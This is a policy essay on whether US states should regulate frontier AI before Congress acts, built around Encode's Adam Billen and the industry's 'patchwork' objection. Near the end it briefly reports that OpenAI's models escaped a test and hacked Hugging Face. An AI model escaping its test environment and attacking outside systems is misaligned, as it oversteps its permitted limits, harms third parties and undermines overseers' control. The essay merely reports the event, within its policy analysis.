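# Adam Billen's case for state regulation of frontier AI and his answer to the "patchwork" objection

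## Who Adam Billen is and how the dispute over state AI laws arose

Adam Billen is co-executive director of Encode, an American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. He argues that states should be free to legislate on the safety of the most advanced AI models until Congress does. The Trump administration and many investors and AI companies want the federal government to block state AI laws. They say that the combined burden of differing state rules slows American developers and helps China, a claim usually called the patchwork objection.

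In 2025 Adam Billen was vice president of public policy at Encode and spoke for it against a proposal to suspend state AI laws. Encode credits him with helping to defeat the proposal. It also lists among his work the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against non-consensual intimate images, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems that Congress put in a defense bill. Encode co-sponsored the California law, SB 53, with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that helps shape and promote a bill. When the bill's author announced its main amendments in July 2025, Encode (2025) quoted its founder, Sneha Revanur, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, rather than Billen.

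### Frontier models and preemption

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation a developer uses in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Very few companies train at that scale.

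Three states have passed laws aimed at these developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December with agreed amendments. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026.

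Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so if Congress validly forbids states to regulate something, their laws on it have no effect. Courts sometimes find preemption that Congress never stated, either because a state law conflicts with a federal scheme or because federal rules are thorough enough to fill a whole field. That field tends to be smaller than people expect. For example, Charlie Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism* that courts held that the Atomic Energy Act displaced state laws on building and operating nuclear plants but left many other state laws about those plants in force.

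The AI moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 was an unusual form of preemption. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI and, in Bullock's words, "replaced it with nothing". Congress had used preemption to deregulate before, as in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting federal rules on the same subjects. But that act did not affect state law on airport zoning, lost luggage and much else. Bullock could find no precedent for a ban as broad as the AI moratorium without an elaborate federal scheme to replace the state laws.

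Under a federal standard, Congress sets requirements that override state rules on the same subject. Depending on how the law is drafted, the standard can be a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force. This matters for judging Billen's case because an argument against leaving a gap in the law does not automatically count against a federal law that fills it.

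### The moratorium of 2025

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested the idea at a hearing in May 2025. Some technology executives welcomed it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulation.

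House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium in their main tax and immigration package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The text, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority through reconciliation, whereas an ordinary bill would have needed, by Bullock's count, seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

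Encode had started organizing before the House voted. On May 21, it joined Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, and two others in leading a letter from 77 organizations against the provision. By June 28, when Encode (2025) announced a further letter to the Senate, the number of organizations had passed 140. Separately, 260 state lawmakers, led by a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat, wrote to Congress opposing the provision, and Encode published a statement by Billen supporting their letter.

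Senate rules bar most non-budget provisions from reconciliation bills, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money and renamed it a "temporary pause". According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about the ban's effect on state child safety and privacy laws, agreed with Cruz to shorten it from ten years to five and exempt some state laws. The deal fell apart during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in offering an amendment to strike the whole provision. It passed 99 to 1 on July 1, with Cruz voting in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

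Encode called its part in this "instrumental" and cited five open letters in about six weeks on behalf of more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* names the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents too. Because the opposition was so broad, it is hard to say how much difference any one group made.

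Catastrophic risk from advanced models, the subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, was a small part of the public case against the moratorium. The coalition letters focused on sexualized AI companions and social media algorithms, and Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. A senator could vote to strike the moratorium and still want only the federal government to regulate frontier developers, so the 99 votes do not show that the Senate supported state regulation of frontier models.

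### The defense bill and the executive order

On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again, this time by adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as one it has to pass. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote in protest. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise announced that the bill would not include the measure, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

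President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the law firm Sidley summarizes in *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* (2025). He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways to preempt state law under their existing powers. He ordered his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own purchases of AI. Those exceptions do not include safety rules for frontier developers.

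A president can direct federal agencies to sue, to withhold money where a statute lets them, and to propose rules, but a state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it, the state repeals it, or Congress or an agency with the power to do so overrides it. Andy Jung (2026) points out in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that litigation is limited because each suit deals with one law and the challenger has to prove that the law is invalid. Jung, who works for the technology policy group TechFreedom, thinks Congress is the right place to settle the question of preemption, but he concluded in June 2026 that states "remain in the driver's seat".

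The agencies moved slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026, but by late June the Commerce Department had not published its list, which the Federal Communications Commission needed before it could begin. The FTC missed its March deadline too. On July 1 it voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

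The task force has come closest to a victory in Colorado. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9 to stop the state from enforcing its 2024 AI Act, a law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to hold off on enforcing the law, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung counts this as a win, but the court never decided whether the law was valid, because the legislature replaced it with a weaker one, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. The suit put pressure on the state but set no precedent that the department could use elsewhere.

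In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs. A federal judge was weighing an injunction, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota one deals with frontier safety.

### Congress in 2026

The White House turned back to Congress on March 20, asking in a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the first detailed House answer on June 4, when they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

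This proposal differed from the moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people deploy and use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

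Safety advocates generally liked the bill's federal duties and disliked its preemption of state law. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged it harmful on balance as written, because it would preempt so much state law.

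On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Most state AI laws, including protections for minors, would be unaffected, but transparency and incident reporting are the focus of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill better than the June draft but again objected to its preemption clause.

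In September, Reuters reported that three senators were negotiating a separate bill to make AI developers design against catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were Cruz, the Commerce chairman; Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and Thune, the Republican majority leader. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and it would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, and the terms came from two aides, a lobbyist and one other person close to the talks, so they may well have changed since. Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

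On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, the House bill, that is more favorable to the states. Its "floor preemption" would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by November 29. Broadband Breakfast still listed as unsettled who would decide whether a state law is more protective, and whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passes a statute.

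As of the start of December 2026, Congress has enacted no law that displaces the three state frontier laws. New York is preparing to enforce its rules. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, reported on November 18 that Attorney General Letitia James had set up an office to do so. Democrats take over the House in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

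## Billen's argument for state action while Congress has not acted

Billen made his case in short press statements during the moratorium fight of 2025, so a reader has to assemble the argument from several of them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is already hurting people. While the House's moratorium was before the Senate, Billen warned in a statement from Encode of "harms that are already happening" and named deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud.
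2. Congress has not dealt with these harms, and technology companies can keep it from doing so. "Big Tech knows it can stall legislation in Congress," Billen said on June 28, 2025, when Encode announced its letter to the Senate.
3. States have supplied whatever protection exists. In the same June 28 statement, Billen said that for over a decade victims had relied on state governments for "what little protection they have" against social media, and now against AI.
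4. Therefore, if Congress cancels state laws and puts nothing in their place, people lose the protection they have.

Billen's conclusion depends on Congress putting nothing in place of state laws, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes an op-ed by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Without a clear plan for a federal response, Amodei wrote, a moratorium would mean "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

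Congress had acted on one of Billen's own examples, deepfake pornography. Shortly before the House passed the moratorium, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Billen had worked on and which makes such pornography a federal crime. The free-market R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* cites the act as a case of Congress creating a national approach. But the act deals with only one kind of abuse, and Congress had passed nothing on the safety of advanced models. In November 2025, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, complained that the federal government had yet to "even seriously discuss" a comprehensive AI safety law.

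Billen offered no evidence on June 28 that companies can stall Congress, but the claim is plausible. Blocking a bill takes less influence than passing one, because opponents need to stop it only once, whether in committee, by filibuster or by delaying it until the session ends. Companies may therefore be able to stall Congress even though industry support did not get the moratorium through the Senate. Opponents of AI regulation have raised $125 million for a political committee called Leading the Future, according to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur.

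The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) counted AI bills in all 50 states that year and around 100 measures adopted or enacted in 38 of them. This count of legislative activity doesn't show how much protection the measures provided.

### From deepfakes to frontier models

Billen's examples of present harm have little to do with frontier safety. Deepfake laws punish people for using AI tools to harm identifiable victims, while frontier safety laws require a handful of companies to prepare for accidents and misuse that mostly have not happened. Encode's website lists the worry that AI could hurt children alongside the worries that it could enable bioweapons or escape human control. Even if states handle deepfakes well, they may not be the right governments to oversee the training of the most powerful models.

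Present harms help the case for frontier laws when Congress proposes a ban broad enough to cover state laws on both, as the moratorium did. They don't help against a narrower bill that spares the laws on present harms. A lawmaker could accept everything Billen said about deepfakes and still vote for the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would have left state protections for minors alone.

The argument also has a timing problem, because on June 28, 2025, none of the three state frontier laws had taken effect, and the RAISE Act was still waiting for the governor's signature. For frontier models, the moratorium would therefore have blocked new state protections rather than removed existing ones. Billen needed a further reason for states to act on dangers that had not yet arrived.

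Andrews reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that when the RAISE Act passed, Billen said it would prevent a repeat of what happened with social media, where policymakers had passed no significant legislation. He said the legislature had chosen to protect New Yorkers from harms "rather than waiting until they're already here".

The comparison with social media is in one respect stronger than Billen made it. Social media's harms built up over years, and legislators could in principle have changed course as the evidence came in. The RAISE Act, as passed that June, addressed events such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Legislators who waited for the first such event before acting would be too late to prevent that harm.

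But the comparison with social media also counts against relying on states. Billen himself said they had provided only a "little protection" from it, and no moratorium was stopping them from providing more. The social media years are much stronger evidence that Congress is slow than that states can regulate effectively in its place.

Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. The AI Alliance, an industry association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, objected that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might cause. That is true, but the RAISE Act requires safety protocols, annual reviews and incident reports, and the reports would give regulators some of the missing knowledge. Omaar, a critic of state regulation, calls incident reporting vital in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* because regulators can learn from real failures. Alex Bores,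 the act's sponsor in the Assembly, told Andrews that the bill largely copied voluntary commitments that companies had already made to the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Bores said the companies' behavior had not matched those commitments.

### The moratorium's funding terms

Encode also objected to how the Senate version would have pressured states. The broadband money Cruz used as leverage came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which had already committed $42.45 billion to the states, and the bill added $500 million. On June 27, 2025, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian, who advises on what may go in a budget bill, would let the ban's conditions apply only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

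Encode answered the next day that a state taking any of the new money would still put its full share of the older $42.5 billion at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, had already read the text the same way. They explained that one part applied the ban only to states that accepted new money, while another let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the ban, without limiting this to the new grants. So a state could accept a small part of the $500 million, later break the ban unintentionally, and lose its entire broadband grant.

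Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* gives the example of Utah, which had already passed AI disclosure laws and had an allocation of $317 million. Utah would have received less than $4 million of the new money if the government had divided it in the same proportions as the old.

Cruz's office replied that taking the money was voluntary and that only states that took it could lose earlier funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). This concedes Encode's point about the states that accepted. Cantwell still disagreed, arguing that the Commerce secretary could force a state to accept the money by refusing to approve its broadband plan. Bullock and Arnold saw a smaller danger for states that declined. If the Commerce Department withdrew an old grant for another reason, such as poor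 performance, it could attach the ban when it paid those funds out again.

Encode also predicted that the ban would encourage states to put broad private rights of action in every future AI bill. A private right of action lets an injured person sue a company directly. Encode's reasoning was presumably that the moratorium barred states and localities from *enforcing* AI laws, so a legislature that could not use its attorney general would have a reason to leave enforcement to private plaintiffs. Companies would then face an unknown number of private plaintiffs instead of one regulator per state.

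This workaround would have reversed the approach of the frontier laws. The RAISE Act, as passed, left enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it was not meant to create a private right of action. SB 53 also relies on the state's attorney general. It is unclear whether the workaround would have succeeded, because a court could have decided that a private suit under a state AI law still counts as the state enforcing it. Companies might also have gone to court, since Bullock and Arnold thought private parties could probably sue states to enforce the moratorium. Their view supports Encode's separate warning about lawsuits that small states could not afford to fight.

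### If Congress passes a frontier law

In 2025, Billen argued against removing state law without a federal replacement. Most of that argument would no longer apply if Congress passed serious rules for frontier developers and displaced only the state rules on the same subjects. Bullock, who opposed the moratorium's approach, calls this kind of exchange "a very reasonable compromise".

It might even leave people safer, because the state frontier laws are modest. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires outside audits, but the company picks and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The Great American AI Act would let federal officials license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and set a minimum quality for safety documents.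 Revanur also puts little weight on the state laws' immediate effect. She told Qureshi that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and that the real gain was "building regulatory capacity" in states that could move quickly if Washington did not.

Neither Billen nor Encode appears to have taken a public position on the Great American AI Act. Revanur came closest in the Qureshi interview, recorded in late May 2026, a week before the draft came out. She described preemption as an attempt to override the California and New York laws "whether or not the federal framework that's replacing it is better", and said preemption's supporters had failed to offer a framework that would satisfy any key part of Encode's coalition. Both remarks suggest that a good enough replacement would matter to Encode, though Revanur did not promise to accept one. In April, Billen told the Washington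 Examiner, for *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), that Encode works with "policymakers at every level of government". This is consistent with supporting a federal law but leaves open what should happen to state laws under it.

The draft of June 2026 went well beyond a one-to-one exchange. Its three-year bar covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and the draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and safety testing before release. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how its authors describe it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a child safety law for chatbots could be displaced if companies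 can comply only by changing how they train a model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Billen's examples of present harm become relevant again because the draft could displace laws like these.

The claim that companies can stall Congress would still apply after a federal law passed. Frontier models change quickly, and rules written in 2026 may need replacing by 2028. If states cannot legislate in the meantime and industry can block amendments in Washington, the country is stuck with the first version. Bullock considers the loss of future state laws a much bigger problem than the loss of existing ones. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published on June 16, 2026, state legislators similarly complained that the draft would "tie the hands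 of lawmakers at a moment of rapid technological transformation". The risk of being stuck with outdated rules gives Billen's side a good reason to want a federal floor, or a ceiling that expires soon, but a weaker reason to oppose every federal standard.

The federal government has begun to act without a statute. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Encode's 2025 warning that there would be "no federal safeguards" therefore needs updating. But Bullock objects that the June order rested on powers designed for other purposes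 and gave Anthropic no due process, and a president can drop such measures as quickly as he adopts them.

The bills before Congress in December 2026 may reduce the conflict. Hashim and colleagues count three serious ones: the revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license before a company releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a House draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None would preempt stronger state laws, which is close to what the California Attorney General's office asked for when it said that any federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". States would also have work to do in the meantime, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

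### Whether state laws make a federal one harder

Omaar, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that state action defeats its own purpose. Supporters describe SB 53 as a bridge until Congress acts, and the law explicitly allows for federal preemption. Omaar responds that once California had enacted these provisions, they became the left-most position in the national debate. Republicans like Cruz would then define themselves against anything from Sacramento, making compromise harder. The Progressive Policy Institute adds that as more states pass laws, their legislators face pressure to defend their own versions, which increases opposition to a federal solution.

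Events since then have gone against Omaar's prediction. Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months negotiating with Trahan and sponsored a draft that took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. Maldonado, writing for the same think tank as Omaar, praised the draft's transparency rules and independent audits in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (2026).

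State laws probably also helped by giving Democrats something to trade. Obernolte wanted preemption and could not find a Democratic partner until he agreed to substantial federal duties for developers. If states had left frontier models alone, he would have had less reason to accept those duties. This is an inference, and the state laws should not get all the credit. Trahan said she was moved by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, and that announcement might have led to a federal bill even if California had not acted.

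The Progressive Policy Institute's worry has proved more accurate. The state legislators who wrote to Congress in June 2026 opposed preemption even though it came with federal rules, and so did many safety advocates. The later bills leave stronger state laws in place, which avoids that fight but removes the main thing Obernolte wanted. He has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

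## The patchwork objection as investors, AI companies and their allies state it

Obernolte wanted preemption because he thought 50 different state regulations would be "an enormous barrier to entry for innovation" (quoted in Frazier and Thierer 2025, *1,000 AI Bills*). Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, both want Congress to override most state rules on AI.

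The patchwork objection combines four claims. Differing state laws raise costs, especially for small firms. Large states end up governing people who cannot vote in them. The Constitution leaves rules on how companies build AI models to Congress. The cost and delay caused by differing laws help China. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and they do not all have the same remedy.

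### Costs and small companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the argument about costs in most detail. It speaks for what it calls "Little Tech", meaning startups and open-source developers. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), the firm's heads of AI policy and legal affairs, argue that a large company can give safety protocols, impact assessments and audits to its hundreds of lawyers, while a startup may not even have a general counsel. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found a 12% drop in small companies' profits, compared with less than 5% for large ones.

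Costs multiply if states ask for similar things in different ways. Frazier and Thierer's example was the May 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which would have required a yearly outside audit. They wrote that if a handful of states copied it, developers would need different auditors in different states, each using different measures. Altman raised the same worry when he complained about 50 sets of regulation, and some Democratic governors share it. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, quotes New York's Kathy Hochul saying that differing state rules are not "a model for inspiring innovation". Hochul signed the RAISE Act three months later.

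People who make this argument often cite the number of bills. Frazier and Thierer counted 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) puts the 2026 total at over 1,500 by March. But most bills fail. The R Street Institute says more than 180 of the roughly 1,200 proposed in 2025 passed, a higher count than the Congressional Progressive Caucus's. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, Frazier says the "vast majority" of the pending state bills are narrow and deal with local concerns. The objection is therefore better judged by a few demanding laws than by the total number of bills.

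The frontier laws are an awkward example of harm to small firms because they apply only to the largest developers. But Perault and Ramaswamy worry that the RAISE Act could reach smaller ones, since New York's legislators amended it to cover distillation, in which a developer bases a new model on an existing one.

### Large states setting national policy

Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." He thinks AI companies will follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so a state that prefers lighter rules never gets to test them. In his view, this undermines the common American argument that states are laboratories that can try different policies and compare the results. President Trump made a similar point in July 2025, when he warned of one state setting a "lowest common denominator" and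 called for a single federal standard.

In his 2025 testimony for the hearing “AI at a Crossroads,” Kevin Frazier argues that one state's rules could affect everyone. Training a frontier model can take months and vast amounts of computing power, so a developer cannot train a separate version for each of the 50 states. If California's rules change how a company trains its model, people in Montana get the changed model too, although they did not elect California's legislators. Frazier told a16z that California may set its own speed limits but should not redesign the engine of every car.

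This reasoning applies best to laws that affect the model itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and that ban would have affected users everywhere. But a company can usually meet SB 53's publishing and reporting duties without retraining its models.

The claim also partly undercuts the argument about costs. If every company follows California's rules, each has one set to comply with instead of 50. Both problems can occur together if states' rules conflict or each state requires its own paperwork, but the patchwork shrinks as one state becomes more dominant.

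The complaint about democratic accountability doesn't depend on cost, and I think it is the hardest of the four for Billen's side to dismiss.

This argument would hold even if compliance were free. But Californians elected the legislators who passed SB 53, and a moratorium would have taken away their say without giving anyone a national law to vote on.

### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and Farlow, in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, says Congress clearly could have used that power to enact the moratorium. Perault and Ramaswamy go further and argue that some state AI laws may be invalid even though Congress has passed nothing. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts treat Congress's power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states. On this view, states gain no extra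 authority when Congress fails to act, which challenges Billen's case for letting them fill the gap.

Courts applying the doctrine ask whether a state law discriminates against businesses from other states, which AI laws rarely do, and whether its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The second test is called Pike balancing, after a 1970 case. Some courts also ask whether the law controls conduct entirely outside the state.

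The main obstacle for a16z is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court noted that farmers could change all their operations, set some aside for California, or stop selling there. Compliance costs alone did not invalidate the law.

Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers lack these choices. Someone who publishes an open-source model cannot keep it out of New York, and a company cannot easily limit a safety disclosure to the risks in one state. Many AI products are free, so their developers have no price to raise. They also describe a developer in Washington State that has no customers in New York but falls under the RAISE Act because another company deploys its model there.

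Two of their claims are hard to reconcile. They say that the RAISE Act contains no provision that strengthens protection against harmful AI, only costly procedures. Yet they also warn that it could stop a developer from releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Blocking such a release would protect against harmful AI, though the drawbacks may outweigh that benefit.

Ramaswamy and Perault also concede in their 2026 article that judges "almost never have the data" to compare costs and benefits. This is a problem for companies that want to overturn a law, because they have to show that its burden is clearly excessive. Ramaswamy and Perault propose that states publish cost estimates with their bills and that companies report compliance costs anonymously.

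The dormant Commerce Clause still has some force. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep *Pike* balancing, and in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled sales outside the state. xAI also used the doctrine in its suit against Colorado, but the suit produced no ruling on the point.

Frazier goes further than a16z and says that frontier regulation belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government. He bases this more on the founders' design than on recent cases. One reason he gives is that AI has made bioweapons easier to create, a danger no state can handle alone. Supporters of frontier laws worry about this danger too, so it is a reason to prefer a federal safety law to no law.

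These critics would all leave states some role in AI policy. The firm, whose slogan is "regulate use, not development", would let states punish fraud, discrimination, deceptive business practices and other harmful uses of AI within their borders. It gives the example of a New York proposal to make companies liable for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Frazier would let states decide how doctors and schools use AI, and Thierer adds policing and elections. This division would let states act on most of Billen's examples of present harm but would rule out laws like SB 53.

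### China

In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that state laws risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining American leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who wrote that article, argued that China would benefit and pointed to the progress of the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Manus. Thierer calls a patchwork "shooting ourselves in the foot", and a16z says China is moving quickly to standardize and scale while American developers deal with conflicting laws.

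The claim about China holds only if state laws slow American developers enough to change their position against Chinese ones. Frazier and Thierer's article doesn't estimate the delay. The claim therefore depends on the one about costs, and those costs would have to be large for the leading developers as well as for startups.

Thierer also makes a security argument that doesn't depend on speed. He argues that state officials lack the classified intelligence and technical expertise that federal officials can use to judge a model's dangers. That is a good reason to give a federal agency the main role in testing frontier models, but a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

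### Removing state law or replacing it

Some opponents of state laws want Congress to override them without replacing them. An op-ed in The Washington Times (2024) proposed that Congress claim exclusive authority over AI and choose "not to regulate it". Frazier and Thierer were open to light federal rules in May 2025, but called the details "secondary" to taking the power to regulate away from the states. They would have accepted either preemption or a temporary "learning period" moratorium. By September Thierer had a fuller plan, in which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would oversee frontier safety and Congress might add transparency requirements.

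Although a16z supported the 2025 moratorium, it also says Congress should govern the national AI market. In January 2026 Thierer joined trade associations and conservative groups in signing Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter that asked Congress to preempt state laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. If Congress preempts state laws first, companies have less reason to help pass the framework, and Billen's warning about a gap in the law applies until the framework passes.

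OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked for relief from 781 state bills in exchange for voluntarily sharing data with the federal government. It later suggested to California Governor Gavin Newsom that the state treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's AI code. In April 2026 it was still warning of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

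By May, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was pursuing what he called "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes this as persuading a "critical mass" of states to pass safety laws that the industry can accept. Encode's Nathan Calvin was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach, including audits. In August, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

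In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to keep supporting state legislation "until Congress acts". So OpenAI still prefers a national standard but no longer asks for state laws to be removed first. In July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had written that the California, New York and Illinois laws were moving the country toward a "common baseline", which would mean they are not much of a patchwork.

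### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Some of the same investors and executives have also funded election campaigns. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. OpenAI was supporting state laws while he funded this campaign to override them.

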